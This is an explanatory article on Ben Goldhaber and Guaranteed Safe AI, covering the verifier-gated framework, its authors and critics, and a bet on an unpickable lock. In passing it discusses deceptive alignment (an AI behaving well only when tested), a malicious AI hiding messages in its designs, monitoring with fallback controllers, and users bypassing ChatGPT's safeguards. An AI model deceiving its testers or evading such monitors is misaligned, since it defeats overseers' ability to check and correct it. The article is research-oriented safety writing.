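# Ben Goldhaber and the Guaranteed Safe AI research community

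## Who Ben Goldhaber is and what guaranteed safe AI proposes

Ben Goldhaber is an organizer and grantmaker in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. He has been a convener and co-author in guaranteed safe AI (GS AI), a family of approaches that check an AI's proposed actions against an explicit model and specification to give a quantified safety guarantee. The 17-author position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family. According to its credits, David "davidad" Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the drafting, while Goldhaber and the researcher Nora Ammann led the coordination and contributed as authors.

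Goldhaber has a degree in foreign service from Georgetown University and began his career in operations and engineering, at Google and financial start-ups among other places. He directed FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley for AI safety researchers, from mid-2023 to early 2025, according to *Ben Goldhaber*, his profile on the website of its parent organization, the research non-profit FAR.AI. By March 2025 he was Projects Lead at the Future of Life Foundation, which looks for gaps in the field and then recruits and funds people to start organizations that fill them. The website of the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit, which he co-organized that month, lists him under this title and also as director of FAR.AI, apparently a mistake for FAR.Labs. In April 2026 he joined Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its staff profile, also titled *Ben Goldhaber*,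 lists his earlier work incubating new organizations at the foundation and his current post as program officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects", with a focus on AI company governance.

Goldhaber's job at FAR.Labs helps explain how someone with his background ended up on a paper about formal guarantees. FAR.AI opened the space in March 2023 and was spending about a quarter of its budget on it when it advertised for a director in *Director of FAR Labs* (2023). About thirty people worked there at first. Goldhaber invited outsiders to apply in *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023), where he called the office "an investment in operations and coordination". His future employer also backed FAR.Labs. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, lists a grant of $1.7 million over three years for it. FAR.AI aimed in part to find promising research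 agendas and help them grow, and GS AI was one that Goldhaber picked out.

### From proposal to approval

Most developers of large AI models build the system first and then test it to find out what it will do. GS AI adds a check before the system acts. An operator asks the AI for a plan, and the AI can be of any kind, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. A verifier then checks whether the plan meets a safety specification and produces evidence that others can audit. To do this, the verifier needs a world model, which is an explicit mathematical description, separate from the AI, of what would happen if the AI took a given action. The safety specification is a formal statement, written in the terms of the world model, of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to estimate how likely the plan is to break the specification, and the plan runs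 only if that risk is below a threshold that people have set beforehand.

The verifier uses a separate world model outside the AI, where engineers and subject experts can read it and object to it. A newcomer may confuse this with the picture of the world that a large language model presumably already has inside it. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Goldhaber and Ammann for The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, was well into the conversation before he realized that there could be two world models.

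Labenz then offered a self-driving car as an example. A neural network takes in camera images and outputs steering and braking commands. The world model is Newtonian physics applied to the objects around the car, the specification rules out collisions and violent changes of speed, and the verifier simulates the next few moments under each command before the car executes it. Goldhaber liked the example but added that a car should almost never cross a double yellow line, yet should cross one to avoid a person in the road. A rule that simply bans crossing would therefore be wrong when someone's life is at risk.

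Dalrymple and colleagues also state the gate mathematically. The policy π is the rule the AI uses to pick its next action from everything it has seen and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because modellers are often unsure of the probabilities. For example, an engineer who cannot tell whether a surge in demand has a 2% or a 5% chance can enter the whole range. The specification ψ gives each pairing of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, which can be read here as the chance of breaking the rules. The verifier V computes or estimates that value and may return a range. The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set, such as all values from 0 up to one in a million.

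This means a plan is rejected unless it can be shown to be safe. If the verifier can only place the risk "somewhere between 0 and 30%", the plan fails, even though the true risk may be tiny. Greater uncertainty therefore leads to more rejections, and enough of it makes the check useless. Ammann gave the example of screening for dangerous molecules. If the model of toxicity is too crude, it can never rule out danger, so the laboratory never synthesizes anything.

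Ammann told Labenz that the specification and the acceptable level of risk should be open to collective decision, whereas at present a single research team may decide by itself that a system is safe enough. This makes the framework attractive even to people who care little about formal methods, because a written specification and a numerical risk threshold give regulators and the public something definite to argue over.

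### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, though Goldhaber used the same one-in-a-million figure when he talked about power infrastructure in the interview. Suppose an AI controls part of a power grid. Each plan it proposes, say a schedule for switching lines and generators, may run only if the verifier can show that its chance of breaking the specification is at most one in a million. The controller runs 10,000 plans a year. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong cannot be larger than all the separate chances added together:

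10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100, or 1% a year.

The sum is an upper limit whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the exact figure is about 0.995%, so the sum is only a slight overestimate. A regulator who finds 1% a year too high can tighten the threshold to one in ten million per plan, which lowers the yearly limit to 0.1%.

But each of those millionths is a probability within the world model, which may be wrong about the real grid. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model will stay safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each plan counts as one step and the model is wrong about only one plan in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over a year of 10,000 plans is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%, even if the verifier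 has proved every plan perfectly safe in the model.

The proof by itself therefore cannot guarantee more than a 37% chance of a year without a blackout. This doesn't make the chance of a blackout 63%, because a wrong prediction is often harmless. For the model's errors to add no more than another 1% to the yearly risk, the model would have to be wrong about at most roughly one plan in a million, which is the same standard the plans have to meet.

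Modelling errors also tend to occur together. Engineers who forgot the effect of extreme heat on transformers would have a model that is wrong about every plan in a heatwave. If they put the chance of some such omission at 5%, the yearly limit is about 6%, and further work on the verifier cannot bring it below 5%.

Once a plan is running, the operators monitor it by comparing what happens with what the world model predicted, and they take control away from the AI if the two start to diverge. Switching the AI off may not be enough, because a grid, like a moving car, still needs a controller. GS AI systems should therefore have a simpler, more trustworthy backup that can bring things to a safe state. The operators can also approve plans for a limited period, after which the system enters a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. This shortens the period each proof has to cover. Ammann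 described this layer as practically important but noted that not all the co-authors would stress it equally. It helps most with errors that show up gradually, and little with mistakes that do their damage almost immediately.

### Why supporters think testing is not enough

Developers mostly judge the safety of an AI model by evaluations (standard sets of tests) and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Neither produces a number like the 1% above. If red-teamers find nothing, the system may be safe, or they may have looked in the wrong places. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated over several months and whose safeguards users bypassed within a day of its release. This example is weaker than the more general arguments, because it is old and because persuading a chatbot to break its rules is quite different from mismanaging a grid.

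One of them is about the number of tests needed. The position paper gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. That "probably" is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. To be 95% confident that the grid controller's plans fail less than once in a million, a tester would need about three million plans in a row without a failure, which would take 300 years at 10,000 plans a year. A simulator would shorten the wait, but it is also a world model, and someone has to show that it matches the grid.

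Another problem is that a test result carries over only if the system meets similar situations in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it will. Other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Attackers will look for inputs the testers missed. A capable AI may recognize that it is being tested and behave well only then, a possibility that researchers call deceptive alignment. A powerful system also changes the world it operates in, so earlier tests become less applicable the longer it runs.

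Supporters compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes their goal clear enough, but it is weak evidence that AI can follow the same path, because bridges do not adapt to their inspectors, and bridge engineers already had most of the physics.

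GS AI researchers differ on how far these arguments count against testing. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) argues that trying to avoid harm is not good enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that harm should be impossible under the laws of physics. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already called proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Theirs is the strictest approach in the GS AI family. The position paper, which both men also signed, is milder. It treats evaluations as part of a portfolio of methods, to use alongside formal guarantees and to rely on if dangerous systems arrive before the guarantees are ready. Goldhaber agrees, and told Labenz that evaluations are "very valuable" and that he wants them to build on a theoretical reason for thinking a system safe in a given setting.

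### What the guarantee depends on

A GS AI guarantee always has the form "if the world model is right, the risk is at most this much". Critics can fairly object that the world is too complicated to model well enough for such a guarantee to be worth anything. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, as in the calculation with ε, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, which suggests that good enough models are possible. Third, every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, including the assumption that tests resemble deployment, and using a world model at least requires people to write them down.

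The last answer is the strongest. Ammann made the same point to Labenz, that once the assumptions are explicit, an outsider can name the part of the model that is wrong. The second answer is incomplete, because a machine's ability to predict the world does not show that people can have a model they can read and check. The paper concedes that this may not be possible for human behaviour, since an accurate model of a person would itself be a general intelligence. It proposes that the world model list a range of things a person might do, instead of predicting which one they will do, and that the verifier find the plan safe for every one of them. This is sound, but it makes the gate even more conservative.

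Some proofs depend on assumptions about things their models leave out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware, whose physical behaviour the proofs took for granted. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose extending the proofs to cover chips and sensors, so that they depend only on the laws of physics.

However, physics does not define what counts as harm, and the guarantee covers only what the specification mentions. If the grid specification limits voltage and frequency but leaves out a hospital's power supply, a plan that cuts off the hospital can still fully meet the specification. A stand-in for "harm" that works well enough in ordinary conditions may also fail when a capable planner searches for the best plan the rules allow.

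For these reasons, the case is most convincing where the world model is good and the rules are short. Ammann said the framework is not meant for producing a verifiably safe chatbot, and that she was excited about using it for nuclear plants, power grids and checking software. Goldhaber agreed about where to start but would say "not yet" of chatbots. He compared his approach to an oil spot, starting with hardware, software and physical infrastructure and spreading outwards as AI tools make models and specifications easier to build. He said he was still very uncertain whether it could spread as far as the messier parts of human life.

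## How the 2024 workshops and paper joined separate research agendas

Goldhaber traces the joint paper to the international AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Dalrymple, the physicist Max Tegmark and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio realized there how far their separate safety agendas had begun to converge. In the paper's acknowledgements, Bengio, Tegmark, Dalrymple and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell thank the summit's hosts and call this discovery "a key causal factor" in the paper's creation.

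Goldhaber learned of the overlap by talking to Dalrymple and others. FAR.AI wanted new agendas to incubate, so he and Ammann set out to write a joint paper and hold a series of workshops to establish where the agendas agreed. FAR.AI's list of *Past Events* includes only one workshop under the GS AI name, in Berkeley on 19 April 2024, so any others were probably smaller. The paper appeared online in May.

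FAR.AI's page on the Berkeley meeting, *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, describes the participants as scientists who had "independently converged" on one family of approaches. Goldhaber's more careful wording, "to some extent independently", fits the evidence better. Tegmark had already written with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Some of the authors also drew on the researcher Eric Drexler, who had proposed building AI from separate parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the solution. Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that the three-part design is new, and trace it to a problem-solving program from 1961.

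Some of the authors had also met at an earlier workshop with much the same purpose. In October 2022, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) held the three-day *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop* in Berkeley on "provably safe and beneficial" AI. (NSF is the US National Science Foundation.) Russell gave the overview of AI safety, and his Berkeley colleague Sanjit Seshia covered formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. Vikash Mansinghka spoke on probabilistic programming, a way of writing world models as readable programs that handle uncertainty. Russell and Seshia later became core authors on the position paper, and Mansinghka is thanked in its acknowledgements for feedback. The participants had to draft a research roadmap to help the NSF decide whether to fund a programme of up to $40 million over three years.

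The idea of a joint programme was therefore already circulating before Goldhaber took over FAR.Labs in mid-2023. Bengio and Dalrymple were collaborating by February 2024, two months before the Berkeley workshop. Goldhaber and Ammann contributed by getting a much larger group to agree on a text, and it's hard to say whether the others would have managed that without them.

### What each agenda brought

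Bengio starts from the danger of an AI that is confidently wrong. Ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data even when others fit equally well. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), proposes that the AI keep all the plausible explanations in play, weighted by their simplicity and their fit to the data. It should reject an action a in context c if, given the data D, it finds any hypothesis H for which

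P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold.

In the power grid example again, with made-up numbers, one theory of how the grid behaves has a 95% probability and predicts no harm from a certain switching plan. A rival theory has a 5% probability and predicts a 40% chance of a blackout. The probability that the rival theory is right and a blackout follows is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. With a 1% threshold, the AI refuses the plan, while a system that used only the more likely theory would go ahead.

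There are far too many hypotheses to check individually, so Bengio would train a large neural network to estimate the probabilities and search for the dangerous cases. Its estimates should approach the correct values as computing power grows. Before then, the network may give almost no weight to a plausible theory, and in the grid example it would then approve the plan. Bengio considers this the most serious type of error. As a partial remedy, he wants the AI to consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it misses only theories that people have missed too. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*, reports that Bengio's newer research has since improved his outlook "by a big margin", though this is his assessment of his own work.

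Dalrymple would rather have a proof than an estimate. He set out his agenda in Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In it, human experts use AI tools to help write the world model in a mathematical language designed for the purpose. The system must then produce a certificate that the probability of harm stays below the limit. Bengio agrees that such a certificate would be "even better". The two differ mainly on what is achievable and how soon.

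Tegmark and Omohundro want even stricter proofs and fewer neural networks. In critical parts of a system, they would replace the networks with conventional software that a computer can verify. An AI could write this software from scratch, or researchers could extract what a network has learned and turn it into code. Bengio's method, by contrast, depends on neural networks and improves as they get bigger.

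Members of the family think very differently about world models, as their proposals for DNA synthesis machines show. These machines could be used to make a dangerous virus. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), would model how each protein of a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and flag the DNA sequences that could help a virus get inside. That test alone would also flag many useful sequences, including some gene therapies, so she would build up a store of antibodies that neutralize the flagged proteins and refuse synthesis only where no such antibody can be found. Omohundro, commenting under her post, would have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences instead of judging their safety automatically. The proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make anything else. His version is much more plausible because it needs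 hardly any biology, but it leaves the hard part, judging which sequences are safe, to the board and can't approve a sequence the board has never considered.

Christian Szegedy, then at Elon Musk's company xAI, contributed a plan for the verifier. An AI would read the mathematical literature, translate ordinary prose into formal statements and try to prove them. A proof-checking program would confirm the successful proofs, and the AI would train on them to improve at both translating and proving. AI provers were already improving quickly. Replying to critics, Ammann cited a rise from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, and provers have gone far beyond that since. But a better prover doesn't make the world model more accurate. Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann was answering, had argued that the greatest difficulties come before the proof, in modelling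 and specification.

Seshia brought long experience of verifying machines that contain machine-learning parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but it is much easier to define what the whole car must not do, such as hit a pedestrian. Seshia therefore writes the specification for the whole system and breaks the proof into smaller proofs about its parts. Since many of those parts have no specification of their own, he tries to derive automatically what each must guarantee to the others.

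Russell's agenda is about what people want. He and his co-workers describe a game in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows, so the AI can do well only by paying attention to the person. A specification could then require the AI to be provably beneficial to that person. This doesn't fit easily with a short written list of forbidden outcomes, which is closer to what Ammann defends. The position paper also acknowledges a known weakness of Russell's approach, which is that even unlimited data about a person's behaviour usually fits more than one account of what that person wants.

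### How one paper could hold them

Seventeen people at 13 institutions signed the paper. Dalrymple and Skalse led the drafting, and the six core authors were the researchers whose agendas are described above alongside Dalrymple's. The other nine were contributing authors, including Goldhaber, Ammann and Joseph Halpern of Cornell, who has worked on mathematical definitions of harm. At the end of the podcast, Goldhaber credited the two lead drafters with "a tremendous amount of work". The technical ideas came mostly from other people, and he described his own part, with Ammann, as pushing the project forward until there was a clear paper to share.

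The paper requires every approach in the family to have a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, but the rigor of each component can vary. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on its own scale, by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
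| Safety specification (0 to 7) | Level 2: rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Level 4: formal logic, with neural networks supplying some human concepts | Level 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | Level 2: a standard set of tests | Level 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | Level 10: a firm limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

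Bengio's method would reach Level 2 on the world-model scale, or Level 4 if the result passed further checks. A model that provably follows from the laws of physics is also at Level 4. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by using a very strict model of a car's sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Researchers who disagreed about the right method could therefore work within the same framework and treat their differences as a matter of how much rigour was practical in a given setting.

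Joining the agendas made the idea of a guarantee vaguer. The paper's definition accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", one that becomes exact only as computing power grows without limit, so that it can include Bengio's approach. But according to its discussion of verifiers, strong guarantees need Level 8 or above, where a search that stops after a finite time can at least show how much it has left unchecked. Ammann places asymptotic proofs at Levels 6 and 7. Their reliability improves with more computing power, but she concedes that no particular estimate from such a method can be trusted, which makes them insufficient for an operator who has to decide today whether to run a plan.

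Readers noticed the problem early, in the online discussion of the announcement by Dalrymple and colleagues. One suggested an experiment to test whether a malicious AI could hide messages in its designs. A sceptic replied that the experiment was worth doing but amounted to "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe".

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also allows for methods outside the family it defines. It treats evaluations as part of the same portfolio and describes another possible way to get a numerical guarantee, by making the AI's own decision rule readable and proving it safe directly, without a separate world model. The authors suspect this would usually be harder, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, but they leave the question to experiment.

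The paper's authors were not all so modest afterwards. In his comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro wrote that any safety approach effective against powerful AI must use formal methods, whereas Ammann was defending GS AI as one worthwhile investment among several. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the drafting workshop but turned down co-authorship, complained in the same comments that advocates stick to well-understood domains when they argue that GS AI is feasible, but invoke the dangers of near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He added that these were often different people. A paper with so many authors is open to this complaint, because a reader can combine one author's ambitions with another's caution into a position that none of them holds.

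### Goldhaber's reasons for a common framework

Goldhaber expected that spelling out what the agendas shared would clear up confusion and so draw more people into the field. It gave newcomers a vocabulary, though not always a clear one. In the discussion of the announcement, one reader asked whether the simple assumption that a system will meet the same kind of data in use as in training would count as a world model. The reply was that in a sense it could, though the term was generally intended to mean something far more detailed. Another reader asked whether anyone was building toy examples to show that the concept worked.

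There is little evidence on whether GS AI attracted new people. FAR.AI made it one of the themes of its Vienna workshop in July 2024, which shows only that the organization kept promoting it. The Guaranteed Safe AI Summit listed nine speakers for March 2025, seven of whom had co-authored the paper. Organizers naturally invite the best-known people, so the list is weak evidence about who was in the audience, but it doesn't suggest that the framework had quickly brought in new leaders.

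He also hoped that the framework could unite people who worry about AI risk with their critics. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it was "almost common sense" to want to know under what conditions an AI running a nuclear plant or a power grid is safe. He pointed to the paper's diagrams, which place agendas from outside the group on the same scales, including that of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI catastrophe. LeCun didn't sign the paper, and the inclusion of his agenda doesn't show that he agreed with the framework.

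The paper did bring together Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who had publicly warned that AI might threaten human survival, and academics such as Halpern, Seshia and Columbia's Jeannette Wing, who are better known for work on making computer systems reliable. They could all sign it partly because it treats present-day harms and extinction as problems that call for similar engineering. But a shared vocabulary doesn't resolve the doubts of the critics Ammann answered, who mostly didn't object to wanting guarantees but questioned whether anyone could get them for the systems that matter most.

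Goldhaber's most ambitious reason came from his growing worry about developers or countries racing each other, even with AIs that were not badly misaligned. If rivals could all inspect how a guarantee was produced, he argued, they might cooperate on better world models and on specifications that reflect many people's preferences. Ammann described the alternative, in which a developer announces that it has built human-level AI and solved the safety problem, and asks everyone to trust it. Its rivals don't know whether either claim is true, or whether the developer took their interests into account, so they have little reason to hold back.

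Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which became possible because each side could verify what the other was doing. A proof may be extremely hard to find, but a few hundred lines of code can check it, and rivals can read those lines for themselves. Cryptography could let a developer prove that a system has some property without revealing commercial secrets. An assurance based on red-teaming is harder to share because outsiders would need to see much more of the system before believing it.

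But a valid proof may describe a different machine from the one being inspected. Dickson asked how an inspector could know that the real circuits match those in the proof and contain no back door. Ammann answered that cryptographic signatures can tie a certificate to a particular system, and accepted that the hardware must then be secure against tampering. Rivals could therefore rely on the certificates only if they all trusted the chips. They would also have to agree on the world model and the specification, and checking those takes far more than a few hundred lines of code.

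The idea is most plausible for narrow claims. Ammann's example is a proof that a computing cluster trained a model within an agreed limit on computation. Rivals could check such a proof without first agreeing on a theory of harm.

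## The 2024 project list and the bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber planned to move from narrow claims to broader ones through an "oil spot strategy" of starting in the easiest domains and spreading outwards. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the first verified systems would be useful even if no others followed, because they would give criminals and rogue AI agents fewer ways to attack. He also hoped that finished models would fit together, so that the protected area would grow as the domains were connected.

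Joining separately verified systems may be the hard part. Suppose one team verifies a grid controller on the assumption that the phone network works, and another verifies the phone network on the assumption that it has power. Both proofs can be correct, and a storm can still bring down both systems because each depends on the other. Ammann accepted in the interview that domains interact in ways that separate models miss, and would count those interactions as extra uncertainty. That uncertainty weakens a GS AI guarantee, so guarantees should get weaker as they cover more domains, unless someone models the interactions too.

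Goldhaber had also heard the objection that GS AI would take a massive effort even in a single domain, and he thought this was "very true". He was still more optimistic than the critics because he expected AI tools to make the work much easier before superintelligence arrived, and the public to be more open to huge engineering projects as AI made the world stranger. Ammann added that a team can reuse and improve a world model for years, whereas developers have to repeat their evaluations for every new AI model.

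### Fourteen projects

In July 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro discussed where provably safe AI might go next, and a summary appeared online in August. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that human-level AI was likely by 2027. It concludes that people should mostly prepare for future AI tools instead of building large systems with the existing ones. Software that safely controls an industrial process might take a team a year to build in 2024, but two years later an AI might produce a formally verified version in an afternoon if someone had already written down the requirements. The post also recommends having plans ready for the aftermath of a serious AI-enabled attack, when governments would suddenly want secure infrastructure.

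Its 14 project ideas fall roughly into four groups.

| Purpose | Projects |
|---|---|
| Writing specifications | Better methods for writing them; translation between formal languages; a library of reusable specifications |
| Building models | Formal versions of common statistical and machine-learning methods; models of physical systems, of security and cryptography, and of mechanical engineering; digital twins (detailed simulations of real systems) |
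| Demonstrations and hardware | A proof that a given kind of attacker cannot push a system into an unsafe state; an unpickable mechanical lock; secure hardware components; small, fully verified networks |
| Organizing the work | A development process for GS AI systems; industry standards and the verification of treaties |

The projects vary enormously in size. A small team could attempt the unpickable lock, while a physics-based formal account of every engineering discipline could occupy whole professions.

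The specification library would collect safety rules from many fields, along with tools for adapting and combining them. In the earlier example, where the grid engineers forgot the hospital, the library might already have contained a rule about essential services from another project. The post also proposes an adversarial process in which people or AI systems keep looking for gaps and adding rules to close them. Combining rules is harder than collecting them because rules can conflict. When a pedestrian steps out, a car may have to break "never cross the double yellow line" to obey "never hit a pedestrian", and somebody has to decide which rule takes priority. The post leaves open how anyone would know that a collection was complete.

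The demonstration networks are meant to persuade. A team would build something small, such as a camera system, and prove it secure from the chips up to the software. Policymakers could then look at a working example and copy it after a disaster.

The mechanical lock is the smallest complete test of the approach. The world model would describe the lock and the tools an attacker might push into it. The specification would require the lock to open only for the right key, and the verifier would have to show that no sequence of movements by those tools can open it. In ordinary locks, the part that senses the key's shape also checks whether the shape is correct, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro suggested in the comments that the two functions be separated, so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals anything about the right key.

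A reader pointed out that the proof would depend on what counts as picking, for example whether an electronic "key" that probes the lock and adjusts its own teeth is a pick. Omohundro agreed that every security proof is relative to a class of attackers, and said that for the most critical infrastructure the class should include anything that obeys the laws of physics.

### What the critics doubted

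Hatfield-Dodds explained in a comment on the post why he had turned down co-authorship of the position paper. He respected its authors and supported the research as part of a diverse portfolio, but found the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and overly dismissive of other approaches". He saw safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology, so he thought a proof about the technical part couldn't guarantee it.

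He proposed writing a world model and a specification for a biology lab that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt. Esvelt is a biologist known for work on gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a wild population. A rule against making anything that spreads would stop this research, while a rule allowing approved experiments would leave the difficult judgement to whoever approves them, as Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences does. Goldhaber replied by quoting the paper's caveat that GS AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees. His reply answered the charge of dismissiveness but didn't provide a specification for the lab.

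Another commenter, who had worked in cryptography, doubted that anyone could formalize human values in time. Cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler ideas, and still sometimes proved a scheme secure under a definition that turned out to be wrong. The commenter imagined an AI using a convincing but false argument to talk someone in an impregnable fortress into giving up their goals. It is unclear whether that person is still secure in any sense that matters, even though the fortress was never breached.

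Omohundro answered that society first needs rules that can withstand AI-driven attacks on voting, banking and communications. It could specify procedures such as voting precisely and leave the deeper questions to the people who use them. The commenter thought this was more feasible but far less ambitious, since a correctly implemented vote does nothing about AI-designed bioweapons. He or she also asked how it could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro said the modest projects were only the first layer, and that he would welcome a pause if one were possible. He was probably right about the order of work, but he only sketched how the later layers would deal with the harder dangers.

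The most technical dispute was over whether anyone could calculate useful limits on what a neural network will do. Hatfield-Dodds expected the project on machine-learning methods to fail because graphics chips round numbers in different ways and don't always add them in the same order. Omohundro replied that a proof can use an interval certain to contain the result of each step, rather than the exact result, and then show that the final interval lies outside the unsafe region.

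One commenter objected that such intervals grow until they are useless, even in tiny networks. Omohundro illustrated the problem with x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1, because it allows one term to be 0 while the other is 1. Splitting the interval in half and calculating each half separately narrows the range to ±½, and using 1,000 pieces narrows it to ±0.001. But a function of three inputs, each cut into 1,000 pieces, needs a billion separate calculations, and a large language model has far more than three inputs.

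Omohundro expected advanced AI provers to find much tighter limits, but acknowledged that bounding large networks might not be a fruitful approach. He preferred to have the AI write a simple program or controller, along with a proof that it is safe, and let only that program act. The commenter replied that cleverer ways of calculating limits would run into a similar explosion, and that an attacker who controlled the rounding errors in a large model really could steer it into dangerous behaviour. In that case no method could prove the model safe, because the claim would be false. The commenter also said that letting only proven programs act would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if the rule had to cover every dangerous use. That objection was more about how much performance people would give up for a proof than about mathematics, and the acceptable loss surely differs between a dam and a chatbot.

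One reader thought the list would take at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI help, because programmers would have to change their habits and a great deal of physical equipment would need replacing. Omohundro said that programmers needn't learn formal verification if they can tell an AI to do it. He had no comparable answer for the equipment, and suspected that the big changes would come only after AI had caused disasters.

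### The bet

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that the machine-learning project or the lock would fail. He called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber took the bet on the lock, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000, and the two had agreed on the main terms by mid-October 2024.

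- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification doesn't show that the lock cannot be mechanically picked, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
- If the locks do exist, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick them and failed, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
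- The outcome is neutral if it is unclear whether anyone really produced the locks, or if nobody made a credible attempt to pick one. Each man then gives half his stake to a charity they both accept.

The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys, with the lock unpickable for each, and the pickers must be able to study it beforehand. The arbiter is Raemon, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, who expected to defer to a majority vote of the team that runs the site. Goldhaber had questioned the need for three copies, since even one would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that somebody might bend a part during a picking contest, and Goldhaber accepted the requirement. Hatfield-Dodds also seemed to suggest a neutral result if only one lock was made, which conflicts with the first condition, so Raemon might have to rule on that case. The two men never defined "pick".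 One reader argued that finding a good definition was a large part of the challenge, and that the arbiter should judge the designers' choice.

If neutral outcomes are ignored, Goldhaber breaks even when his probability of winning, p, satisfies

10,000 × p = 1,000 × (1 − p), so p = 1/11, or about 9%.

A possible neutral outcome lowers this slightly, because it would cost him $500 instead of $1,000. He therefore only needed to think the lock was a little more likely than one chance in eleven.

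About six months later, Goldhaber wrote that his probability had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start by then, and none had. At 10% the bet would have been worth $100 to him on average, while at 5% he would have lost an average of $450. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how far someone might get with better AI alone. In the same period he objected to a description of GS AI as vaporware. He agreed that it had no compelling demonstrations yet, but said the paper was less than a year old, ARIA and others were funding many projects, and no GS AI researcher he knew of had promised significant results in 2024. That is a fair defence of the field, but it doesn't apply to the lock, because he had agreed to a deadline for it.

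In July 2026, the comments under the post showed no result or concession. Hatfield-Dodds will win at the first deadline, 31 December, unless three locks of a verified design exist by then. In *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026), the engineer Shane Wighton presents a new gear-driven lock in which turning the key moves the whole mechanism out of reach of any tool, much as Omohundro had suggested. To count for the bet, it would also need a formal proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and at least three copies.

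### How far the AI tools have come

The post's forecast about AI tools has fared much better than the bet on the lock. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested whether language models could write both a program and a proof that it meets a given specification (*A benchmark for vericoding*). The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proving to an automatic solver, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the proofs usually have to be more explicit. Each set of problems was different, so the differences in success rate don't only reflect the languages. That November, Tegmark predicted that the success rates would soon get much better.

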